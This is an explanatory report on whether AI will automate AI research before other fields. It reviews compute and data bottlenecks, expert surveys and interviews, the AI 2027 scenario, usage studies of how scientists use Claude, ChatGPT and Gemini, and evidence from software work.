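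In a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested several ways around the shortage. *Situational Awareness Summarized* lists them: automated researchers could run small tests, reserve large ones for ideas with huge potential gains, make software do more with the same chips, spend extra time avoiding bugs, and develop better intuitions about what will work. These steps could make the supply go further, but large training runs would still need many chips.

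Scarce chips are a stronger objection to runaway progress than to automating AI research first. A fivefold speed-up would be a huge advantage over rivals. In the example above, the shortage would reverse the order only if it more than halved the value of getting a better model sooner. The shortage could also push companies towards their customers more directly, because a chip running an automated researcher can't serve a paying user at the same time.

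### Data bottlenecks

Data shortages affect AI research too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes three phases. AI first matches people at AI research, then improves rapidly by working on its own software inside data centres, and finally learns the jobs of the wider economy. In the first phase, models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. If training on one skill continues to do little to improve others, companies may have to build training data for most parts of the research process, which Forethought thinks could cause a significant delay.

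AI companies are nevertheless well placed to fill these gaps. They can watch a model fail at a research task, ask their own experts what went wrong, and test a solution on real work. This supports the essay's premise about familiarity and is a more concrete reason for it than general expertise.

AI might also reach human level in AI research and then temporarily fall back below it. Models learn today's techniques from millions of articles and programs that people have written. If a model invented a technique as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, no such material would exist for the new technique. Forethought calls this setback a "paradigm tax" and expects companies to overcome it, for example by having AI generate the missing examples.

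For other fields, Forethought accepts that today's methods need too much data, but expects automated researchers to invent methods that learn from as little data as people do. If a thousand people in one job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Many firms would refuse to allow this today because the resulting AI could help their competitors, and employees might also resist. Forethought thinks exclusive contracts that limit the AI to working for the firm that supplied the data could overcome much of this. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the rapid second phase.

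Reed thinks it would take much longer, because records of most work don't exist. The internet contains actual code, but for other jobs it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better learning methods can't make up for the missing records, and Reed doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell whether a new method would work on problems they had never seen.

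Forethought proposes developing learning methods on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones, such as a video game or an old government computer system. AlphaZero is a precedent, since the same learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network it trained on chess can't play Go.

Forethought's case is more convincing for ordinary jobs than for science. Recordings can teach a system to do what chemists already do, but they can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The sudden change Paleka predicts therefore seems more likely in accounting than in drug development. Reed and Forethought disagree about how soon other fields would follow AI development, but neither gives much reason to think those fields would be automated before it.

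### Testing the premises

The nature of the work explains some of the evidence for this argument equally well. Paleka observed in 2025 that coding agents were almost the only competent agents available. AI companies had put great effort into coding, but code is also plentiful and easy to check. A fairer test would compare AI research tasks with tasks from other fields that are equally digital, checkable and well documented. If AI learned the AI research tasks first, that would be evidence that developers' effort and familiarity with the work matter.

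Workers in other fields may cooperate with automation if they are paid. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI has hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. This is only partial evidence against the premise that workers will stall, because former bankers have less to lose than current ones.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data about other fields arrive slowly | Models stay weak in fields with money and willing partners but few records of the work | Models learn unfamiliar jobs from a few months of recordings |
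| Workers in other fields stall | Staff refuse to share records, and adoption lags where models are already capable | Workers readily sell demonstrations of jobs they still hold |
| AI developers accept the risk | They keep automating their work after their employers stop hiring | They refuse to train their replacements |
| AI developers know their own field best | AI learns AI research tasks before equally checkable and well-documented tasks elsewhere | AI learns both kinds of task at about the same time |
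| AI research gets the most effort | Companies devote more staff and training data to it than to any other field | Most of the effort goes into office work for paying customers |
| The field with the most effort finishes first | An AI company keeps most of its pace without its researchers while other fields still need theirs | Another field reaches that point first despite receiving less effort |

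## What experts predicted about the order

In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to drive trucks, sell goods in shops and perform surgery decades before they could do AI research. In interviews in 2025, most interviewees described a short path from AI that codes well to AI that does AI research. Enough time has passed to check some of the older predictions.

### The surveys of AI researchers

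Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest surveys on this subject. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that Grace repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. A fourth round followed in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

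Some questions were about tasks and others about jobs. In the 2023 wording, a task is feasible once one of the best-resourced AI labs could get AI to do it within a year. A job is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

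In 2016 the team asked about four particular jobs and then about all jobs. The table shows how many years respondents expected each to take, grouped by where they had studied as undergraduates:

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 |

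All three groups expected AI researcher to be the last of the four jobs to be automated, at least 33 years after any of the others. The exact dates are not very reliable, though. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI to automate every job five years before it automated AI research, which is impossible because AI research is a job.

Respondents expected it to take 43 years, until about 2059, for AI to be able to do mathematics research. That was the latest date for any of the 32 tasks in the survey. The task was demanding, as it required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, and also to come up with the theorems.

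These numbers seem to put mathematics well before AI research, but the survey asked about mathematics research as a task and AI research as a job. Respondents gave much later dates whenever a question was about jobs. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every job by 2116. A job is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and her coauthors don't know why the dates are 69 years apart.

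The 2023 survey allows a fairer comparison because it added some tasks from AI research. One was to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. Respondents expected AI to do this before it could produce publishable mathematics. The comparison is still imperfect because a person supplies the question for the machine-learning paper, while the AI has to find its own theorems. But the result suggests that respondents to the 2016 survey placed AI research so late partly because they were asked about the whole job.

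### Whether researchers put their own job last

Respondents still put AI researcher last of the four jobs in 2023, but four jobs are too few to show that they put their own job last overall. The survey also asked them to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. Computing and mathematics includes programmers and statisticians as well as AI researchers, so many respondents named work like their own, but even among these five categories, about 70% of the answers were in the other four.

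People may think their own job is especially hard to automate because they know its hidden difficulties. An AI researcher knows how often a promising result turns out to be a bug, but may know much less about what surgeons do when an operation goes wrong. AI researchers may also rate their own job as harder to automate because they know more than surgeons do about what AI can't yet do. Grace surveyed only AI researchers, so the results can't separate these explanations. Asking surgeons and chemists the same questions would help. If every profession put itself last, the rankings would probably reflect people's familiarity with their own work more than the limits of AI.

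The surveys also can't test the idea that AI developers will automate their own work first because they try hardest to. Respondents were told to ignore whether a lab would choose to do the work when they answered about tasks, and to "think feasibility, not adoption" when they answered about jobs. Someone could believe that AI research is harder to automate than surgery and still expect AI companies to automate AI research first.

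### How much the wording matters

In 2023 Grace's team asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance that it would be reached by a given year. The two questions should produce the same forecast. For machines that can do every task, those asked for a year gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for a probability implied 34 years.

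The forecast dates also depend on the method of combining answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data by treating "all tasks" and "all jobs" as one question and using the median curve instead of the average. This moved the 50% date to 2073, between the two published dates. On the automation of all jobs by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Few of them therefore held the view implied by an average date in the 2110s.

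The ranking of the four jobs is probably more reliable than the dates, because the team used the same wording for each job. AI researcher came last in every region in 2016 and in both later surveys. Comparisons between a task and a job are much less reliable.

### How the predictions have turned out

The mathematics forecasts now look far too late. In 2016 respondents expected AI to need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Nine years later, an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. An OpenAI model has since disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem open since 1946, as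 The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). However, the forecast for publishable theorems also required AI to choose what to prove, which solving a famous problem doesn't test.

Forecasts for physical work, by contrast, were too early. Respondents in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still put this in the future. Respondents in the later surveys also predicted later dates than those in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers. The order stayed the same, but the predicted date for AI research moved closer to the dates for the other jobs.

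Most of that change came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI Impacts reports that the predicted date for automating AI researchers became about 25 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among people who had to name a year, the typical date became about 22 years earlier for AI researchers but hardly changed for proving publishable theorems. A year of rapid progress in language models led AI researchers to change their forecasts for their own job but not for mathematics, where AI would soon advance quickly.

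These errors fit the explanation based on the nature of the work, since mathematics is digital and checkable while folding laundry is physical. Respondents seem to have focused too much on how hard a task is for people and too little on how easily AI can practise it.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but reveal more of their reasoning. In 2024 Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI, and they expected AI to take over engineering before choosing which ideas to pursue. In a study for Forethought, Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers which steps would speed up and which would become bottlenecks if AI fully automated AI research.

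The largest of these studies is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). It is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

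Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then takes over parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles on its own. One company researcher said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

Fifteen of the experts also distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was judging ideas, because AI can already produce plenty of them. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre but a few are extremely valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance, so there may be few good examples for a model to learn from.

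Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a major breakthrough. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, and one recalled a series of confident objections that had "just turned out to be false". But they work for firms that benefit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those firms. Academics have the opposite incentive. One said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion, meaning AI that improves itself faster and faster, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

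This split could also affect Grace's surveys, because people in industry were 61% as common among respondents in 2023 as among non-respondents. The effect was probably small at the time, since most of the personal characteristics the team checked had no significant link with the forecasts.

Self-selection is a bigger problem in the interviews. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed, but almost everyone they approached already had some connection to the subject.

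The interviews also covered only AI research. They are good evidence that researchers expect coding to be automated before research judgement, but they can't show whether chemistry will be automated before or after AI research.

AI research could also get ahead because of who has access to the models. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Keeping such a model private would deny it to competitors and save scarce computing power. If companies did this, biologists might have to wait for a model that the companies' AI researchers were already using, even if it was equally good at biology.

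Other participants thought companies would need the revenue too much to do this. One company researcher pointed out that AI companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". This supports the premise that developers know their own field best, but the researcher used it to argue that companies would sell their models to experts in other fields. Those experts could then automate their own fields at the same time.

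Participants in the Georgetown workshop that Toner and colleagues ran in July 2025 agreed that companies already use AI to speed up their own research and will probably use it more. They disagreed about whether this would lead to ever faster progress or run into bottlenecks. More data may not settle the question soon, because rapid progress now is consistent with a bottleneck near the end of the process.

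### The order in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives the most explicit order. An AI company first builds a system that codes better than its best engineers. It then uses many copies of that system to build a better AI researcher, which helps create AI that surpasses people at everything. Most of the economy changes only after that. The scenario places all the research milestones in 2027.

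The forecasters have since changed their predicted dates more than their predicted order. In late 2025 they pushed back their date for the full automation of coding by a few years, then moved it earlier again in 2026 after coding agents improved faster than they had expected.

Short-term forecasts are a limited test of this scenario. Epoch AI says a survey of predictions for 2025 helps track an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI's abilities. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Accurate benchmark forecasts support the early part of the scenario, where AI gets better at coding, but they are much weaker evidence that automated research would then bring rapid progress everywhere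 else.

Grace's respondents tended to be sceptical of that later step. Her team asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 29% rated the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, and 47% rated it unlikely. The 2016 figures were almost the same, at 29% and 50%.

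Specialist forecasters also think such a large acceleration is unlikely. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives median answers of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. It also gives a higher estimate of 18% for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at projects lasting a month. These numbers are rough because the survey had only 18 participants.

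### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

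These dates are about two decades later than those in *AI 2027*, but the two forecasts don't necessarily disagree about which field comes first. The panel's milestone depends on when AI automates the *last* non-physical occupation, so a panellist could expect AI to automate AI research in 2030 and still answer 2050 because one other occupation will take that long. But they would have to reject the idea that automating AI research quickly leads to automating all other non-physical work.

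The panel has also been too cautious about coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set of these problems. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

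That error makes the panel's later dates less convincing for work that resembles programming. It is weaker evidence about occupations where good work is hard to score, which are the most likely to determine when AI overtakes professionals in every non-physical job.

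## What usage records show across the sciences

Between September and November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use its models. Anthropic's is the most useful for comparing fields because it measures use in each field relative to the number of researchers.

Before chatbots, the main evidence came from published papers. Gao and Wang (2024) found that AI was spreading quickly across 19 disciplines and that papers using it attracted extra citations. In Google's study *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) cite this research but point out that papers appear long after the work and give an imperfect picture of who uses AI. Authors' own statements don't fill the gap. In the Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann says that most journals let authors use AI if they disclose it, but few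 authors do.

### How Anthropic sorted its records

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 came from the Claude chat app and Cowork, a version for office work, and 78,135 came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sample includes only people on personal plans and excludes programs that call Claude Code automatically, so it probably misses most of the work inside AI companies.

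A language model, rather than Anthropic's researchers, read and labelled each session transcript, and the researchers kept only the labels. The model first decided whether a session was scientific research. It then assigned the session to one field, one subfield and one task from SciNet, a catalogue of scientific work with 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. 박's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), explains that SciNet applies O\*NET's way of describing jobs to science. SciNet's creators built it with a language model and checked it against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. SciNet also estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task.

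To measure labelling errors, Anthropic tested the model on 5,000 invented transcripts with known answers. It chose the right field for 83% of them, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69%. The task score fell to 64% after excluding transcripts that were too easy because they contained the wording of the correct label. Anthropic also repeated its analysis using only the sessions the model had labelled confidently, and the main correlations barely changed. Comparisons between whole fields are still more reliable than comparisons between individual tasks.

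### The ranking of fields

Computer science accounted for 11.9% of Claude sessions, engineering for 8.4% and medicine for 7.7%. Larger fields produce more sessions, so a fairer ranking divides each field's share of sessions by its share of the world's researchers. Computer scientists are 4.3% of researchers, so they used Claude 2.8 times as much as the average researcher. They produced 32.7% of Claude Code sessions, which is 7.6 times their share of researchers.

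Mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists also used Claude more than expected for their numbers. Chemists, who work in laboratories, and medical researchers, who spend much of their time with patients, used it less than expected. Claude Code was unpopular in the humanities and in the social sciences apart from economics. Anthropic sorted sessions by research topic, counting a biologist's program as biology, so these gaps don't come from treating all programming as computer science.

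AI and machine learning researchers are 1.2% of the world's researchers but produced 5.0% of Claude sessions and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions, which is 4.2 and 12.7 times the average per researcher. If SciNet counts the subfield as part of computer science, the figures for all other computer scientists are 2.2 and 5.6 times the average, so AI researchers used both products about twice as much as other computer scientists did.

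That gap fits the argument that AI developers are unusually willing and able to automate their own work. The nature of the work doesn't easily explain it, since other computer scientists also write code they can easily test. But AI research may involve more coding than fields like the theory of algorithms, and about a quarter of the subfield labels in Anthropic's test were wrong. Computational biology, computational linguistics and computational neuroscience also ranked high, so whether research is done on a computer seems to matter a lot in any discipline. Robotics ranked high too, even though its results have to work in the physical world.

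### Heavily used tasks and important ones

Anthropic grouped the tasks into eight kinds of activity and compared each one's share of sessions with its share of research time. These four show the largest contrasts:

| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
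| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in both products. The time shares cover only research. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their working time on teaching, reviewing and other duties, which would remain even if they delegated every research task.

Anthropic also asked 528 scientists which activities matter most for research results. They ranked ideas and hypotheses first and data gathering second, but people use Claude relatively little for either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists the company's possible explanations. Gathering data often takes physical work, and scientists may prefer their own ideas or distrust AI's. They may also develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else, in which case the true share of use for ideas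 is higher. Most respondents already used AI and worked in the life and health sciences, so mathematicians might have ranked data gathering much lower.

The low share for ideas also depends on the product. In Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers that Anthropic released in beta in June, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time. In biology and biomedicine, the AI worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. People who choose a specialised research tool probably bring it harder problems, so the tool may explain only part of the difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that this autonomy applies to particular tasks and doesn't show that Claude can run a whole project unsupervised.

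### Scoring what AI could do

To test whether scientists use Claude where it is most capable, Anthropic scored each research task by how well AI could do it. A language model compared tasks two at a time and judged which one AI could do better. As in chess ratings, a win raised a task's score and a loss lowered it. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives plotting data and running statistical tests as examples from the top fifth of the ranking, and purifying a mixture in a laboratory as an example from the bottom fifth.

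Tasks in the top fifth took up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used either product for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks.

The capability scores had a correlation of 0.78 with ratings of how well a task suits reinforcement learning. Those ratings take into account whether someone can check the result, whether a computer can simulate the task and how quickly feedback arrives. The scores also correlated with how much thinking a task needs (0.69) and negatively with how much physical work it needs (−0.57). These results are consistent with Karpathy's and Wei's arguments about checkable work, but they aren't independent confirmation because language models helped to produce both the capability scores and the ratings in SciNet. The correlations could partly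 reflect descriptions of AI's strengths in the models' training data. The usage figures are better evidence because they record what scientists did.

### How much more each field could produce

Anthropic used the scores to estimate how much research each field could produce with the same budget. Its researchers assigned each task to one of five levels, at which AI takes over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. With current models, AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a research project, with a median of 38%.

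They then added costs. In the model, an hour of a researcher's time costs $95 and an hour of an AI agent's time costs $30, but the agent needs only a fifth of an hour to replace an hour of human work. AI therefore does $95 worth of work for $6, or about a sixteenth of the price. Scientists put the time they save into the steps that AI can't do, and those steps limit the total gain, as in the bottleneck formula.

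| Field | Current AI, widely adopted | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times the output | About 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Almost 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

The paper describes these as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, not as forecasts. The highest figure comes almost entirely from the assumed prices, since 95 divided by 6 is about 16. If AI cost half as much, the maximum would double. The model also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials and doesn't fully account for the quality of the hypotheses.

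Laboratory fields gain less because physical tasks take up 38% to 41% of research time in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, compared with about 4% in most fields. Biology, chemistry and materials science could each produce at most three to four times their current output. Jones, one of the study's lead authors, had already published a model that gives a similar result. In that model, with θ at −1, a field that spends 40% of its budget on physical work would produce about 3.3 times as much if the price of its other work fell to a sixteenth.

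The order of the fields depends on the scenario. With current AI, the arts gain the least, producing 1.35 times as much, with anthropology (1.36) and chemistry only slightly ahead. If AI could do all the non-physical work, the arts would produce 15 to 16 times as much, a far larger gain than in chemistry. Research in the arts involves little physical work, but much of it depends on interpretation, which is hard to score when training AI. Better models alone could therefore greatly increase output in the arts, but chemistry would also need better robots. A ranking based on today's usage may be a poor guide to which fields AI will eventually automate most fully.

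About 38% of the scientists in the survey thought AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to do so by 2030. About 40% expected AI to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030 and 64% by 2035, while 16% thought it never would.

### What OpenAI's records add

OpenAI published two reports in 2026, but neither compares fields as directly as Anthropic's study. The first, *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026), used a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2025. It counted a message as advanced if it was aimed at research and needed at least graduate-level knowledge to answer well. During 2025, the weekly number of advanced messages in mathematics and the hard sciences rose by 47%, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. By January 2026, about 1.3 million people a week were sending them.

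Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports that structural equation models, a statistical technique for studying how several variables affect each other, attracted the most users in OpenAI's count. Computational chemistry and particle physics were also common, so even in chemistry, one of the popular topics was a branch that chemists can pursue on a computer. But OpenAI didn't adjust the count for the size of each field, and it excluded the humanities.

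The second report, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), follows 1,819 academic scientists who joined a programme that gives researchers free access to advanced versions of ChatGPT. They worked in biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, or physics. An automatic classifier sorted more than 580,000 of their messages by activity. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 27%.

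About 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while this kind of work made up 4.2% of Claude sessions in Anthropic's study. OpenAI counted everyone who sent at least three messages about ideas over the study period, whereas Anthropic measured ideas as a share of all sessions. Both figures could be right if most scientists ask for help with ideas now and then but spend far more sessions on data and drafts.

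Scientists also usually brought their own problem or idea. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, they supplied a specific problem and asked for help with it in about 35% of the messages about ideas, and asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36%. They asked it to propose a research question in only 23%.

Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, even within the same kind of task. In an accompanying survey, the most common difficulty was the time spent checking and correcting answers, named by 45.4% of respondents.

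The same survey asked 251 participants how long their work would take without AI at the same quality. On average, they estimated about 1.9 times as long. The figure was highest for research software, at 2.83, and lowest for managing research, at 1.35, among eight activities. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts these estimates because, he says, people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. The scientists had all volunteered for an AI programme, so many of them probably were enthusiasts. This bias matters less for comparing activities than for estimating the overall speed-up, since someone who overrates AI may do so for both coding and management.

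The closest thing to a ranking of fields comes from asking participants to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then estimate how long it would take with AI. Among mathematicians and statisticians, 31% expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. These answers reflect hope more than use, but the order resembles the one in Anthropic's records.

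### Google's study and the new bottlenecks

Codreanu and colleagues combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The interactions came from all kinds of users, so the researchers removed personal and educational use, kept only the occupations that do most research, and then used a classifier to separate scientific work from the rest. Scientific occupations used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict.

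The inventory of specialised models covers a part of science that chat records miss. Scientists used general-purpose models for writing, coding and general analysis, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and generating data in their own fields, with little overlap between the two. In the survey, scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. A biologist who uses AlphaFold every day but rarely opens a chatbot would hardly appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records, so those records may understate how much biology depends on AI.

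Scientists in the survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. But speeding up the early stages of a project has left more work for the later ones. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

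Among the scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that the need for checking affects fields very differently, since a proof is much easier to check than a prediction about what a protein does.

These answers from working scientists support the idea that slow experiments hold back laboratory fields. But they are opinions about the past two years, and Google recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A bottleneck could also move because a laboratory lost money or staff.

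### Comparing the three companies

The companies measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. The table shows which fields or kinds of work ranked high and low on each measure.

| Measure | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude use relative to number of researchers | Computer science, mathematics, statistics, social sciences | Chemistry, medicine |
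| Anthropic: modelled gain from current AI | Statistics, computer science | Arts, anthropology, chemistry |
| OpenAI: share of scientists who expect a ten-year discovery within three years | Mathematics and statistics, computer science | Engineering |
| Google: kinds of work that AI speeds up | Quantitative and computational work | Physical experiments and validation |

Computing and mathematical work ranks near the top each time, and physical work near the bottom. Engineering is harder to place. It accounted for the second-largest share of Claude sessions, but relatively few engineers in OpenAI's survey expected AI to shorten a discovery dramatically. One reason may be that engineering has many researchers, who can generate many sessions even if AI helps each of them only a little. Engineers also often have to build and test what they design.

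The agreement is reassuring because each company has records only of its own customers. If programmers prefer Claude Code to its rivals, Anthropic's records would exaggerate how much computer scientists use AI compared with everyone else. The companies' records differ more on tasks. Data analysis was the largest category for Claude, but Axios reports that analysis and calculation made up the smallest share in OpenAI's January report. The companies use different categories, and their customers may also differ in how they use the models. A scientist could use one company's model for text and another's for data.

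Outsiders can't resolve such differences because they don't have the usage records. Anthropic acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data, and that their published analyses often focus on questions the companies chose. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run studies on Claude's usage data.

Anthropic's study covers personal plans and OpenAI's covers academics, so neither is likely to include much of the work that AI companies' staff do to produce the leading models. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for the argument that AI developers automate their own work first. AI researchers' heavy use of Claude shows that people who understand AI use it a lot, but it doesn't show how much of a leading company's research AI now does.

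### Heavy use, limited output

Heavy use is not the same as automation in Cotra's sense, because a session counts the same whether Claude ran a whole analysis or corrected one line of code. The number of sessions could fall as automation advances, because one request for a finished study might replace fifty smaller ones.

Use also depends on who the researchers are. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. All worked with data, yet 39% of the economists regularly used a coding agent, compared with 25% of political scientists, 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. The last two groups were small, and everyone had volunteered for a study that offered free access to Claude. Still, researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically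 female names, and the gap remained within the same discipline and career stage, so differences in the work can't fully explain it.

Agent users had also posted about 75% more working papers than comparable colleagues over the previous six months. Agents may make people more productive, or productive people may adopt agents early. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic ran a randomised trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group over six months (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). None of them had used coding agents before.

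The scientists with free access started 14% more empirical projects, but they didn't post or submit more papers. The earlier gap in working papers may therefore have had more to do with who adopted AI early than with AI itself. However, both groups in the trial used AI, which would make any effect of it harder to detect. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used it, compared with 35% of the control group. An empirical paper can also take much longer than six months to finish, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers.

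## Completed work in software, mathematics, laboratory science and engineering

Finished work is a better guide to how far automation has gone than usage records, which show what scientists ask AI to do but not the results. For each field, the relevant questions are what AI did, how much people contributed, how the result was checked, and what people still have to do. AI probably produces the most work in software, but it has come closer to end-to-end automation in mathematics.

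### Software

In April 2026 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people, and its chief executive said AI was generating 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cast doubt on whether AI had replaced the programmers. They point out that an investor had been demanding cost cuts, and that 150 of the jobs were spread across various roles in a single division.

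Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the share of code AI writes has almost nothing to do with how many engineers a company needs. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more new versions released to users.

They explain the gap by dividing software work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the program, and delivering it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its failures. AI has greatly reduced the work in the second layer. The other two still take time because engineers need to understand the program and the business that uses it.

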